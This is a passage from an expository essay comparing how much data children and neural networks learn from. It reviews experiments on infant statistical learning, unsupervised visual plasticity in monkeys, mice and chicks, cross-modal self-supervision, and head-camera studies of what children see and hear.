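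LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. In the version that Le copied, he wrote that "redundancy is precisely what you need" for self-supervised learning. A learner that predicts one part of its data from another can succeed only if the parts are related. Television static contains more bits than a film of the same length and resolution because it can't be compressed, but nobody could learn anything from predicting it.

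Video is so redundant, however, that 10¹⁴ bytes of it contain much less new information than 10¹⁴ bytes of text. Text can be compressed too, but not as much. English carries about one bit per character and computers usually store it at eight, so perfect compression would make it about eight times smaller. The comparison with YouTube slightly undervalues the eye's data, since the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before sending it to the brain. But the retina can't remove the repetition that comes from looking at the same living room every evening.

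LeCun's tie also rests on an inconsistent comparison, between a child's sight and a model's text alone. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that anyone who counts what children see should also count the pictures that models train on, and should include blind and deafblind people in the comparison. People who have never seen receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes and still learn to talk and reason, so those bytes can't be what makes human learning possible. The section on the child's sensory stream covers this in more detail.

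### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's figure, which is far below the others, is based on how fast people perform tasks. Their clearest example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words, or about 600 characters, a minute. Ten characters a second at one bit each make ten bits a second. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. Identifying one arrangement out of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ takes 65 bits, so this person took in about 12 bits a second. Across the activities they review, the rates run from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

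*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such numbers measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. If the typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force isn't counted. The measure suits typing and cube-solving, where the correct result is clearly defined.

Task performance is a less suitable measure of learning, because a task draws on only a small part of what a person knows. A four-year-old can say which drawer holds the spoons, which stair creaks and what the neighbour's dog looks like. Each answer takes a second or two and conveys a few bits. But the child could answer thousands of such questions, and must have stored enough information to do so.

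Zheng and Meister considered the possibility that the brain stores much more than it can express. They wrote in the first version of their paper that nobody could really disprove this in its most general form, because researchers can find out what an animal knows only from its behaviour, which conveys information slowly. They still thought it unlikely. They calculated that a person who never slept would take in less than four gigabytes in 100 years at ten bits a second.

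They also argued from experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. Even when the kittens tilted their heads, they saw edges only within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. A brain that adjusted perfectly would have learned log₂(180/40) bits, or about two. Other general facts about images, such as how common each colour is, also take only a few bits to describe, and they hold all over the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each spot.

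This argument works well for general facts of that kind, and it shows how one can learn very little from millions of images, but it doesn't extend to particular things. Each face, room and animal a child can recognise differs from the others in its own way, so each adds to the total. A child probably learns well over 72 megabytes and well under 10¹⁴ bytes from four years of seeing, and neither calculation narrows the range further.

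### What "little data" can mean

The Turing lecture's remark that people seem to generalise well with far less experience than machines is true of words but, by LeCun's own arithmetic, doubtful for sight. At the rate in the newer version of his calculation, the learner driver has taken in more than 400 terabytes of visual data in seventeen years.

Totals in words or bytes don't measure how varied the data are. A camera that films one kitchen for 1,000 hours could produce as much data as 1,000 hours of clips from 100,000 different places, but a learner would get a much wider range of experience from the clips. The language data that models and children receive also differ in variety. The training sets of large models contain text in dozens of languages, and Wilcox and colleagues report that computer code made up 17% of Llama 3's training data. A small child mostly hears a few people talking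 about whatever is going on around them. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's language input, concluded that researchers should consider the composition, structure and coverage of that input as well as its quantity.

Children do get little variety in their data, even through their eyes. A child whose family keeps one dog may watch it for hundreds of hours, from every angle and in every kind of light, but see only a few others up close. The ImageNet competition's pictures covered more than a hundred breeds, with around a thousand photographs of each. The child has received more bytes of visual data about dogs than a network trained on those photographs, but from far fewer dogs.

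## Learning from exposure alone

The claim that children get few labels helps the argument about machines only if a learner can pick up something useful by sensing the world without labels, rewards or corrections. Some animals seem to do this in the wild. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) describes the female zebra finch, which hears her father's song as a hatchling, never sings it, and months later uses what she learned to choose a mate of her own species. But to show that exposure alone produced the learning, researchers have to control what the learner senses, and they have done so with babies, monkeys and mice.

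### Two minutes of nonsense

People don't reliably pause between words, so a baby who knows no words can't tell from pauses where one ends and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether babies could find the boundaries from the order of the syllables. In English, "pre" often leads to "ty", because of words like "pretty", but almost anything can follow "ty". The transitional probability measures this:

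P(Y | X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

It tends to be high inside words and low across the boundary between them.

The researchers invented four words, such as "bidaku" and "golabu", and had a speech synthesiser read them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses or stress. Each word came up 45 times and never twice in a row. Within a word, each syllable was therefore always followed by the same syllable, while a word's last syllable was followed by the first syllable of each of the other three words a third of the time.

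Each baby then sat on a parent's lap facing a blinking light while a loudspeaker repeated a single three-syllable string. The string stopped when the baby looked away for two seconds, or after 15 seconds of looking. The parent wore headphones playing music to avoid influencing the baby. One group of 24 babies listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. Another 24 babies took a harder test, which compared the words with strings that joined the end of one word to the start of another. They had heard these joined strings, but less often than the words. They listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to the joined strings.

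The differences are group averages of less than a second. They show that the babies could tell the two kinds of string apart. The babies must have learned this during the two minutes, since strings that were words for half of them were unfamiliar to the rest. Looking times don't show that the babies thought of "bidaku" as a word, were ready to attach a meaning to it, or remembered it the next day.

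The second test also did not show which statistic the babies had used. They heard each word 45 times and each joined string about 15 times, so they might have remembered the more frequent strings. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that babies use transitional probability. Aslin and Saffran add that learners can also use frequency.

The result mattered because many linguists thought babies were poor learners who must owe most of their grammar to their genes. In a commentary in *Science* the same year, Bates and Elman explained that neural networks could already learn regularities in language from very large samples. Sceptics had replied that babies don't learn that way and lack the memory and attention for it. The babies' learning after two minutes of listening was good evidence against the claim about memory and attention. In the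 overview *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) concluded that babies depend on explicit instruction much less than studies of taught facts had suggested. Other researchers have since found the same kind of learning with musical tones, shapes and visual scenes, and in other species.

A real language is far more complex than four words of equal length. Real speech contains an unlimited number of statistics that a baby could track, and most of them are useless. Aslin and Saffran think that evolved biases and earlier learning narrow the choice. For example, a baby can track which words follow which only after finding some words. Learning from exposure, like any other learning, needs an inductive bias.

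### Narrowing in the first year

Over their first year, babies also learn which differences between speech sounds matter in the language around them. They start out able to hear many distinctions that their own language doesn't use, and gradually lose the ability to hear some of them. A baby in a Japanese-speaking home, for example, gets worse at telling an English "r" from an "l". Researchers call this perceptual narrowing. Aslin and Saffran write that children acquire the sound categories of their native language by 12 months "by merely listening" to speech.

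Babies could learn the sound categories of their language from how often they hear different sounds. Suppose sounds vary along a single scale, such as how soon the voice starts after the lips open, which helps separate "b" from "p" in English. Most of the examples a baby hears will form two clusters on the scale if the language has two such sounds, and one cluster if it has only one. A learner that tracks how often each value occurs can work out how many categories there are without anyone naming them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Statistical Learning* traces research on this idea to a 2002 study by Maye, Gerken and Werker. According to Aslin and Saffran, both infants and adults can learn categories this way without any reward.

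Face perception narrows too, as in Dupoux and colleagues' example of babies and monkey faces.

Maturation alone can't explain narrowing, because babies in different countries end up with different sets of sounds. But narrowing is weaker evidence for learning from exposure alone than the nonsense-word experiments are, because researchers don't control what else happens in a baby's home. Parents name the people a baby sees but not individual monkeys. They also respond when a baby babbles, and Aslin and Saffran accept that prompt responses can shape the sounds a baby makes. The section on feedback from other people discusses this further.

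### Objects that change identity

A child has to recognise a cup close up, far away, and at the edge of vision. Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway in monkeys and humans, respond to a particular object across changes in its position and size. One explanation is that the brain learns this tolerance from images that arrive close together in time. Two images that reach the eye a moment apart usually show the same object, so a brain that learned to treat successive images alike would come to recognise objects from many views without anyone labelling them.

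Nuo Li and James DiCarlo of MIT tested this by breaking the rule. In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (2008), as a monkey moved its eyes towards an object, a computer replaced that object with another. They did this only at certain positions, and the neurons' tolerance changed at those positions. They did the same with size in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (2010), and found that the learning didn't need eye movements. It was also fast, changing the neurons' selectivity by about 25% per hour of exposure.

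People learn this way too. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, tested 174 people online. In the tests, a face appeared for a tenth of a second and the participant chose which of two faces it had been. Between tests, participants saw pairs of images in quick succession, one twice the size of the other. Participants who saw the same face in both images got better at recognising that face at the large size, while those who saw two different faces got worse. Performance barely changed on the small versions of those faces, or on faces that did not appear between the tests. The effect levelled off after about 800 pairs and was reversible, since people who saw matching pairs first and mismatched pairs afterwards improved and then declined.

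A model built from recordings of monkey neurons predicted the direction, size and timing of most of these changes without being adjusted to fit the human results. This is one of the few cases in which a change in single neurons quantitatively matches a change in what people can do.

Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, showed how connections between neurons could do this without a teacher. Their rule for changing the strength W of a connection is

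dW/dt = η x f′(a) [ −dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄) ]

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron and z that of the receiving neuron, z̄ and σ² are the recent average and variance of z, f′(a) measures how strongly the receiving neuron reacts to a change in its input a, and η and λ are constants. The term −dz/dt resists changes in the receiving neuron's activity, so the neuron learns to respond similarly to things that appear one after another. By itself, this term would eventually make the neuron respond similarly to everything, but the other term prevents that by pushing the neuron's activity away from its average.

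Halvagal and Zenke used this rule, along with a mechanism that stops neurons from duplicating each other, to train a deep network without labels on pairs of altered versions of the same photograph. A simple classifier trained with labels could then identify the object from the network's output 63.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% from the raw pixels and 27.0% when they removed the first term. The rule also reproduced the changes that Li and DiCarlo had found in monkeys.

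### Networks as models of visual cortex

Researchers can also test which kind of training makes an artificial network respond to pictures most like a brain does. They show the same pictures to the network and to an animal or person, and measure how well the network's responses predict the recorded brain responses. Until about 2020, the best models of primate vision were networks trained on labelled photographs, which seemed to count against the idea that brains learn without labels.

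A 2021 study led by Chengxu Zhuang found that networks trained without labels predicted responses in the primate visual pathway about as well as networks trained with them. The most successful label-free methods are "contrastive", meaning that the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) found that label-free networks also predicted human brain responses about as well as label-trained ones. Their network learned only to tell individual images apart, yet it came to represent pictures of the same kind of thing similarly. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, some units of a contrastively trained network came to specialise in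 faces, bodies, scenes or written words, as some regions of the human brain do.

Networks trained without labels matched recordings from mouse visual cortex better than networks trained with them. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (Nayebi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of networks with recordings from six visual areas. With the same network design, a contrastive method, which uses no labels, scored 41.3%, and training with labels scored 37.3%. The researchers point out that mice never receive category labels, so this result is expected.

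These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because an untrained network also scores well. In one of the simpler designs that Nayebi and colleagues tested, a network with random weights scored 32.8%, training it with labels raised the score to 36.2%, and the best label-free method reached 39.5%. Most of the match came from the design of the network. Where two training methods fit a brain equally well, as in primates, we can't tell from the fit which one the brain uses. The results do show that a network trained without labels can resemble a visual cortex.

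Most of these networks also trained on about a million photographs, far more distinct scenes than a baby sees. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) trained a network on only 10,000 unlabelled images. Each layer starts with fixed filters that respond to edges, then keeps only the combinations of features that vary most across natural images. In 87% of cases, people could recognise what a unit in the last layer responded to, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled images.

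With only 1,000 images, the label-free network predicted responses in human visual cortex much better than the untrained one did, and adding labels to the same images improved its predictions further. Label-free learning followed by labels also worked better than labels alone, but this advantage disappeared at 10,000 images. Learning without labels therefore seems to help most when labelled data is scarce, as it is for a child. A later section covers a more direct test of this, using networks trained on footage from children's own cameras.

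### Mice in virtual corridors

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) compared the brains of mice that learned a task with those of mice that merely saw the same things, a comparison missing from the evidence above. The researchers held each mouse's head still while it ran on a ball floating on air, surrounded by three screens. Running moved the mouse along a virtual corridor four metres long, with walls covered in a texture cut from a large photograph. The team mostly describes two corridors, "leaf" and "circle". A sound played at a random point in each, but only in one corridor could a thirsty mouse get water after the sound. After about two weeks, the mice licked in expectation of water in the rewarded corridor and much less in the other.

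A second group ran through the same corridors for similar lengths of time and heard the same sounds, but was not thirsty and never got water there. A third group ran through corridors with striped walls, to show the effect of the apparatus alone. The main comparison used four rewarded mice, nine unrewarded mice and three striped-wall mice. The corridors moved at a constant speed whenever a mouse ran, and the researchers analysed only data from those periods, so that stops for water would not distort the results.

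A specialised microscope recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once, across many visual areas. For each neuron, the researchers compared its responses in the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are its average responses and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. They counted a neuron as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

After training, many more neurons were selective in a group of areas towards the middle of the brain, beyond the primary visual cortex. This happened in both the rewarded and unrewarded mice, but not in those that had seen stripes. The share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, hardly changed in any group.

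The team then introduced a second leaf corridor, cut from a different part of the same photograph, which never led to water. The thirsty mice licked there at first but stopped after about a week. By then, neurons in the middle areas of their brains distinguished the two leaf textures. The same happened in the unrewarded mice, for whom neither corridor had ever led to water. This may be the study's most striking result, because reward would have been the obvious explanation if the researchers had looked only at the thirsty mice.

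There was one clear difference between the groups. In visual areas towards the front of the brain, the rewarded mice developed neurons that became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water came. The activity began to rise seconds before the first lick, and in the second leaf corridor it was stronger on the runs when the mouse licked. Zhong and colleagues interpret it as a prediction of reward. Unrewarded mice had no such signal. (The section on feedback from acting in the world covers dopamine, the brain's better-known signal about reward.)

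To test whether exposure helped, the researchers trained 23 more mice. Eleven ran through textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through striped ones, and five did not enter the corridors. All of them then spent five days learning which of two textures led to water. The mice that had already seen those textures learned faster than the mice that had not been in the corridors, and the difference was clear on the first two days. By the fifth day all three groups did equally well.

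The comparison with the striped-wall mice, which tests whether exposure to particular textures helps, is less clear. Mice that saw those textures did better only on the second day, the first on which mice had to lick to get water (P = 0.035). The researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and a strict adjustment for five days would require P to be below 0.01. On the first day, the striped-wall mice also differed from the mice with no corridor experience. Some of the benefit may therefore come from being used to the corridors, and measuring how much comes from the textures themselves would require larger groups.

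The study also can't show how vision develops in the young, because its mice were between two and eleven months old and most had grown up seeing normally. The mice also had to run to make a corridor move, whereas Saffran's babies listened passively. Running may even have been rewarding in itself. The researchers took the running wheels out of the cages partly in the hope that the mice would run longer on the ball.

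### When learning seems to need reward

Researchers have long argued that the adult brain changes mainly when the outcome matters to the animal. The title of a 2006 paper by Blake and colleagues makes the stronger claim that adult cortical plasticity "requires cognitive association between sensation and reward". Henschke and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, ran an experiment much like Zhong's but got a different result. Their mice repeatedly saw one striped pattern in a virtual corridor. The share of neurons in the primary visual cortex that responded most strongly to that pattern increased when the mice received rewards, but not in a separate group that saw it for five days without reward.

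The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhong and colleagues also found almost no increase in selective neurons in the primary visual cortex of unrewarded mice, and found changes only in other areas. The studies disagree about the rewarded mice, whose primary visual cortex changed in Henschke's study but hardly changed in Zhong's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that different tasks or measurements could explain this. Henschke's unrewarded mice also had less exposure than Zhong's, and their running did not control what they saw.

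One group of Henschke's mice got rewards at random places in the corridor, without having to do anything to earn them, and the number of neurons preferring the pattern still went up. A mouse can't learn from random rewards what the pattern is or what to do about it, so the rewards seem to act more like a signal that this is a time to learn. If that is right, the mice needed reward but still learned the content of the pattern from exposure, and a child who learned this way would still need no labels. It would also mean that mice in Zhong's experiment could have had a similar signal if they enjoyed running.

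Other recent studies find that reward affects what neurons do. In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, three groups of mice saw the same sequence of images under different reward rules, and the signs of attention in their neurons depended on which images the rules made important. *Long-lasting, subtype-specific regulation of somatostatin interneurons during sensory learning* links changes in one class of neuron, in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch, to the pairing of a puff of air with water. By contrast, *Experience-Dependent Plasticity to Visual Sequences in Mouse Anterior Cingulate Cortex Reflects Familiarity* (Malci, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) examines changes in a frontal area after mice see the same sequences of images over several days.

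The monkey experiments have drawn a similar objection. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review comparing pigeons with primates, points out that Li and DiCarlo rewarded their monkeys for looking at the objects. It adds that in a human version by Cox and colleagues, participants did a task with right and wrong answers, and people did not learn when they just watched. It also cites work by Yamashita and colleagues in which reward-based training was necessary, at least in some circumstances.

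Li and DiCarlo tested part of this objection in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream* (2012). They varied the size of the monkeys' reward and whether it came at the same time as the altered images. The neurons changed at the same rate in every condition, even when the monkeys' task did not involve the objects. The researchers concluded that this part of the visual system learns in a "fully unsupervised" way. The reviewers reply that the monkeys always got some reward, so the experiment rules out that reward guides what the neurons learn, but not that they need some reward to learn at all.

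Zhong's team thinks the brain may use both kinds of learning at once. *Zoning out could be beneficial* (2025), from the team's institute, Janelia Research Campus, describes one component that extracts features from what an animal sees and another that assigns meaning to those features. The mouse results fit this division fairly well, since the middle visual areas changed in both groups but the reward signal appeared only in the mice that could earn a reward.

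Attention is harder to separate from exposure than reward is. Aslin and Saffran accept that attention speeds up statistical learning, although they think learning can happen without it. Participants in Jia and colleagues' study had to tell the same faces apart in every test, which gave them a reason to look closely between tests. The babies in the 1996 study had no task and learned in two minutes, so a task can't be necessary for every kind of learning. But they sat in a soundproofed booth with little else to attend to.

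## What a child's sensory stream is like

A child who looks at a teapot sees it for several seconds from slightly different angles, while someone pours from it and the lid rattles. Successive views mostly show the same thing, and the sounds usually come from what the child sees. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually train on shuffled pictures, so a teapot may come between a lorry and a spaniel, and the order carries no information. Hernandez-Garcia counts the steadiness of the child's experience over time as an implicit supervisory signal, and a learner can use it much like a label.

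The experiments with swapped objects showed that adult monkeys and people use this signal. But these subjects already had years of ordinary visual experience, so the results don't show whether a newborn needs the signal. To test that, researchers have to control everything an animal sees from the moment it first opens its eyes.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Justin Wood, of Indiana University, does this with chickens. A chick can walk on its first day and survive without a parent. It also imprints, meaning it becomes attached to something it sees early on and stays close to it, so researchers can tell what it recognises from where it stands.

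Later experiments build on one in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in white chambers with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a computer-drawn shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that shape and the other showed an unfamiliar shape of the same size and colour. The familiar shape appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. On most trials, the unfamiliar shape was a closer pixel-for-pixel match to what the chick had seen in the first week. Even so, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 87% of the chicks recognised the familiar shape across the changes of view.

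Wood (2016) then varied how the object moved. In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, chicks raised with smoothly moving objects learned to recognise colours, shapes and combinations of the two, while non-smooth motion severely impaired all of this. *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience* reports that chicks raised with non-smooth motion were also worse at recognising objects from new viewpoints. In a third experiment, some chicks saw successive views of the same real object, while others saw the same photographs reordered so that each frame showed a different object from the last. Most chicks in the second group could not recognise even the familiar photographs after seeing them for more than 100 hours. This is the strongest of the three results, since only the order of the photographs differed between the groups.

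The benefit of smooth motion seems to be a matter of degree. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, chicks saw only three images of an object, changing abruptly once a second. They still learned to recognise it from some new angles, though less well than chicks raised with smooth motion (P = 0.05). The chicks shown three images also saw a narrower range of angles, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the motion.

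Some of the evidence on speed is in dispute. One study found that chicks raised with slow and fast objects preferred the slow ones, which would fit the idea that slow motion makes an object easier to learn. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, could not reproduce this. His chicks had no preference between slow and fast versions of a plain cube, and they strongly preferred the fast version of shapes like those in the original study. Lemaire tested preference rather than recognition, so his result does not contradict the recognition experiments. But he also points out that chicks see rapid changes better than people do, and Wood's smooth objects moved at 24 images a second, so their motion may have looked less smooth to the chicks than to the experimenters.

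Surface features matter as well as motion. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise solid-looking objects but not line drawings of the same objects.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else, as if they had teleported. The chicks still behaved as though a hidden object stays where it went. A learner that only absorbed the statistics of its surroundings should have come to expect objects to teleport.

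### Giving a network the chick's view

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) argues that a chick sees few objects but a great many views of them, because every step and turn of the head produces a new image. At ten images a second, with half its time spent asleep, a chick takes in about three million images in its first week. A chick that learns from one object may therefore not need less data than a neural network trained on a million photographs.

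They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera around it, and trained networks without labels on the resulting images. One contrastive training method, which they used with several kinds of network, relies on continuity by matching images up to about 300 milliseconds apart instead of two altered versions of one picture. On the chicks' recognition test, where guessing would give 50%, a small four-layer network scored 52.5% before this training and 77.2% afterwards. Transformers, which start with fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, also learned the task. Most of these networks did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

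The largest training sets held 80,000 images, equivalent to a little over two hours of looking. Networks trained on images from the bare chamber did roughly as well on this test as networks trained on the same number of frames from cameras worn by adults in daily life. On this evidence, seeing a single object from many positions provides enough data to learn to recognise it, and chicks need not be unusually efficient learners to do so.

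The networks had help that the chicks didn't. To score a network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using labels that identified the two objects and usually examples from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. They therefore added a test without labels, which measured whether a network reconstructed images of its own object more accurately than images of the stranger. The convolutional network (the standard design for images, which scans a picture with small repeated filters) passed, as did three of the four transformers. Passing shows that a network reconstructed its own object better, but not that it would choose correctly as often as a chick.

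Machines did much worse when they had to control their own bodies. Pak and colleagues put simple learning programs into virtual chicks and rewarded them for finding novel input. Only 5% learned to recognise their object across views, and 37% imprinted at all, compared with all the real chicks. The reward may partly explain this, since imprinting means staying with what is familiar. The networks were also very small.

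*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that transformers trained on line drawings failed, as chicks raised on them had, whereas convolutional networks succeeded. That success counts against convolutional networks as models of how chicks learn.

Wood draws a broad conclusion from the matching results. *Solving the origins of knowledge* (International Congress of Infant Studies) argues that general-purpose networks with no innate knowledge develop the core skills of newborn animals simply by reducing their prediction errors. The results with teleporting objects, from a study Wood also co-authored, are hard to reconcile with that account. One possible explanation is that chicks learn something about objects before the test, or even before hatching. Another is that evolution supplies this knowledge, which a later section discusses.

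### The cow and the moo

Sight, sound and touch usually carry information about the same events, which gives a learner another substitute for labels. Virginia de Sa worked out how a learner could use this. "Hearing 'mooing' and seeing cows tend to occur together," she writes in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, so the sound can serve as a label for the sight, and the sight for the sound. She called this self-supervised learning, more than two decades before LeCun adopted the term.

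Suppose a learner on a farm sorts animals into two groups, using both sight and hearing. By sight, it puts any animal taller than 1.4 metres with the horses. By hearing, it sorts animals by their calls. If a cow 1.5 metres tall moos, its height puts it with the horses but its call puts it with the cows. The learner then raises the height cutoff slightly, so that a similar animal is more likely to count as a cow next time. In other cases, it uses sight to correct how it sorts calls. It is never given the right answer and needs no names for the two groups.

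It may seem that two unreliable senses would only spread each other's mistakes. Often they don't. Let p be the share of cows among animals of a certain height, and suppose hearing gets a fraction e of each kind wrong, whatever the animal's height. The share of these animals that hearing labels "cow" is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 70% of the animals with a given appearance are cows, and hearing mislabels 10% of cows and 10% of horses, 66% of those animals get the label "cow". The majority label is still correct, as it is for any equal error rate below one half, so the best place for the visual border does not move. Unequal errors do more harm. If hearing misses 30% of cows but never mistakes a horse for a cow, only 49% of the same animals get the label "cow", and sight learns to group them with the horses.

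The two senses could also agree perfectly by calling everything a cow. de Sa and Ballard (1998), in *Category Learning Through Multimodality Sensing*, avoid this by starting from a rough grouping of the data and improving it gradually, which works as long as the two kinds don't overlap too much.

De Sa tested the method on measurements of ten vowels spoken by 75 people. Two networks, standing in for two senses, received different recordings of the same vowel and classified 76% correctly. Training with true labels gave 80%. When she paired different vowels, so that one network always received an "i" when the other received an "a", for example, the score rose to 79%, because sounds that one network easily confused were now often distinct in the other. She measured these scores on the training recordings, and both inputs were sound. The 1998 paper used actual lip movements and speech sounds,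 and each sense again did about as well as a network trained with labels. *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* later scaled up the idea. It groups video clips by their sound and uses the groups as labels for the pictures, which works better than grouping and learning within one sense.

Touch is harder to study because nobody can record what a baby feels. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, estimate it by filming a baby and replaying the movements on simulated bodies, one with 5,000 touch sensors. They also posed a child-sized robot like a 25-week-old looking at its hand. The hand filled most of the robot's view, so a baby in that position would see a large moving image that matched the signals from its muscles and joints. The simulation shows which signals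 are available, but a baby may not use them all.

### Learning without sight or hearing

Children born blind have much less lasting trouble with things usually learned through sight than we would expect if each sense had to be trained by the others. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed blind children in the 1980s and found that, after a slow start, their language at about three was much like that of sighted children. One blind girl even had a sensible meaning for "look". When told to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces up.

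Marina Bedny and colleagues asked adults born blind about the appearance of animals. The blind participants largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour. This would be odd if blind people learned about appearance from descriptions, because sighted people find colour easiest to describe. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur like a mouse and wings like a bird.

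Deaf children provide a sharper contrast because they differ in how much language they can perceive. Those whose parents sign learn language entirely by sight and reach its main milestones at about the same ages as hearing children. Many deaf children of hearing parents get little language they can perceive in their first years, and they often fall behind in language and in understanding what other people believe. Both groups are deaf, so the lack of hearing can't explain the gap, and access to other people's language explains it much better.

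So no particular pairing of senses is necessary for language or for most concepts. A weaker form of de Sa's idea still holds, because a blind child can feel the spoon she hears clatter, and a deaf child can see the hand that tickles him. People who are both deaf and blind have learned language through touch, but the best-known of them, Helen Keller, could see and hear until her second year and had a devoted teacher.

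### What the head cameras show

Linda Smith and Chen Yu, psychologists who helped to pioneer the use of head cameras with babies, found that what a child sees changes with age. Very young babies see many faces, often close up. Towards their second birthday, children see fewer faces and more hands, mostly hands doing something with an object. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes infant footage that goes from slow to fast as the children grow, and reports that neural networks trained in that order recognise things better later.

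Babies also see some objects far more often than others. Smith, Yu and their colleagues found that a few objects, such as cups, spoons and tables, appeared again and again in babies' views at mealtimes, while most appeared rarely. The common ones tended to be things whose names children learn early. Long familiarity with an object may make its name easy to learn, but parents probably also say "spoon" more often than they say the names of rare things.

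Yu and Smith found, too, that toddlers were more likely to learn an object's name if the object was large and central in their view when a parent said it. A toddler's short arms help here, since anything the child holds blocks out most of the rest. (How much children gain by choosing what to pick up is a matter for the section on feedback from acting.)

In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the speech children hear matches what they see. They used 325 hours of speech recorded by head cameras on 19 children, aged 5 to 36 months, in English-speaking homes. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, scored how well each utterance fitted what the camera saw while the person was speaking. To check the scores, they asked people to match utterances to frames, with four options each time, and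 people did better on the pairs that CLIP had scored higher.

Speech closely matched the view in about 12.6% of utterances, with some families near 16% and others near 8%. Adults' speech matched better than children's, and long sentences matched better than short ones. "There's your green chair" scored well. A remark about the cows the child would see back in Ohio scored poorly, and it would give a learner relying on de Sa's method the word "cow" with no cow in view.

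The true figure is probably somewhat higher. CLIP gave low scores to some pairs that people could match, the automatic transcripts got about a third of the words wrong, and the count left out cases where the child turned to look just after the parent had finished speaking. At 487 utterances an hour, the rate behind one of the earlier estimates of children's speech input, one in eight is about 60 matches an hour and several hundred a day. But the child has to find them among seven times as many utterances that don't match, whereas a network trained on captioned pictures gets mostly good matches.

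### Blurred beginnings

Newborns see poorly, and their sight sharpens over months. To find out whether this gradual sharpening matters, researchers have studied people who missed it. Project Prakash, founded by Pawan Sinha of MIT, treats children in India who were born with dense cataracts (clouded lenses) and who often see a surgeon years later than they would in a richer country.

Children who have just gained sight offer a direct test of whether people must learn to link touch and sight. Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues let such children feel a shape and then asked them to pick it out by eye. The children could match one seen shape to another, but at first they did little better than chance at matching touch to sight. Within days or weeks they improved a great deal, which suggests that the link depends on experience and forms quickly. Critics have replied that the children may not yet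 have seen solid shapes well enough to match them. By contrast, when Elisabetta Versace's group let chicks touch smooth or bumpy objects in the dark, the chicks could tell by sight which kind they had touched, even on first seeing the objects.

Motion helps newly sighted people too. In another Prakash study, patients shown a still picture of overlapping shapes tended to break it into meaningless patches, but they could pick out a shape once it moved. After some months they could pick out shapes in still pictures too. Only a few people took part, but the result agrees with the chick results on continuity.

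Sinha's group noticed that children who gain sight late have lasting difficulty with faces, and proposed that poor early acuity is useful. A baby who cannot see fine detail has to rely on the overall layout of a face, and may keep doing so once details become visible. Children who gain sight late start with better acuity than a newborn, so they miss this stage. The group trained networks on blurred faces and then on sharp ones. These networks recognised both kinds, while networks trained only on sharp faces did badly on blurred ones.

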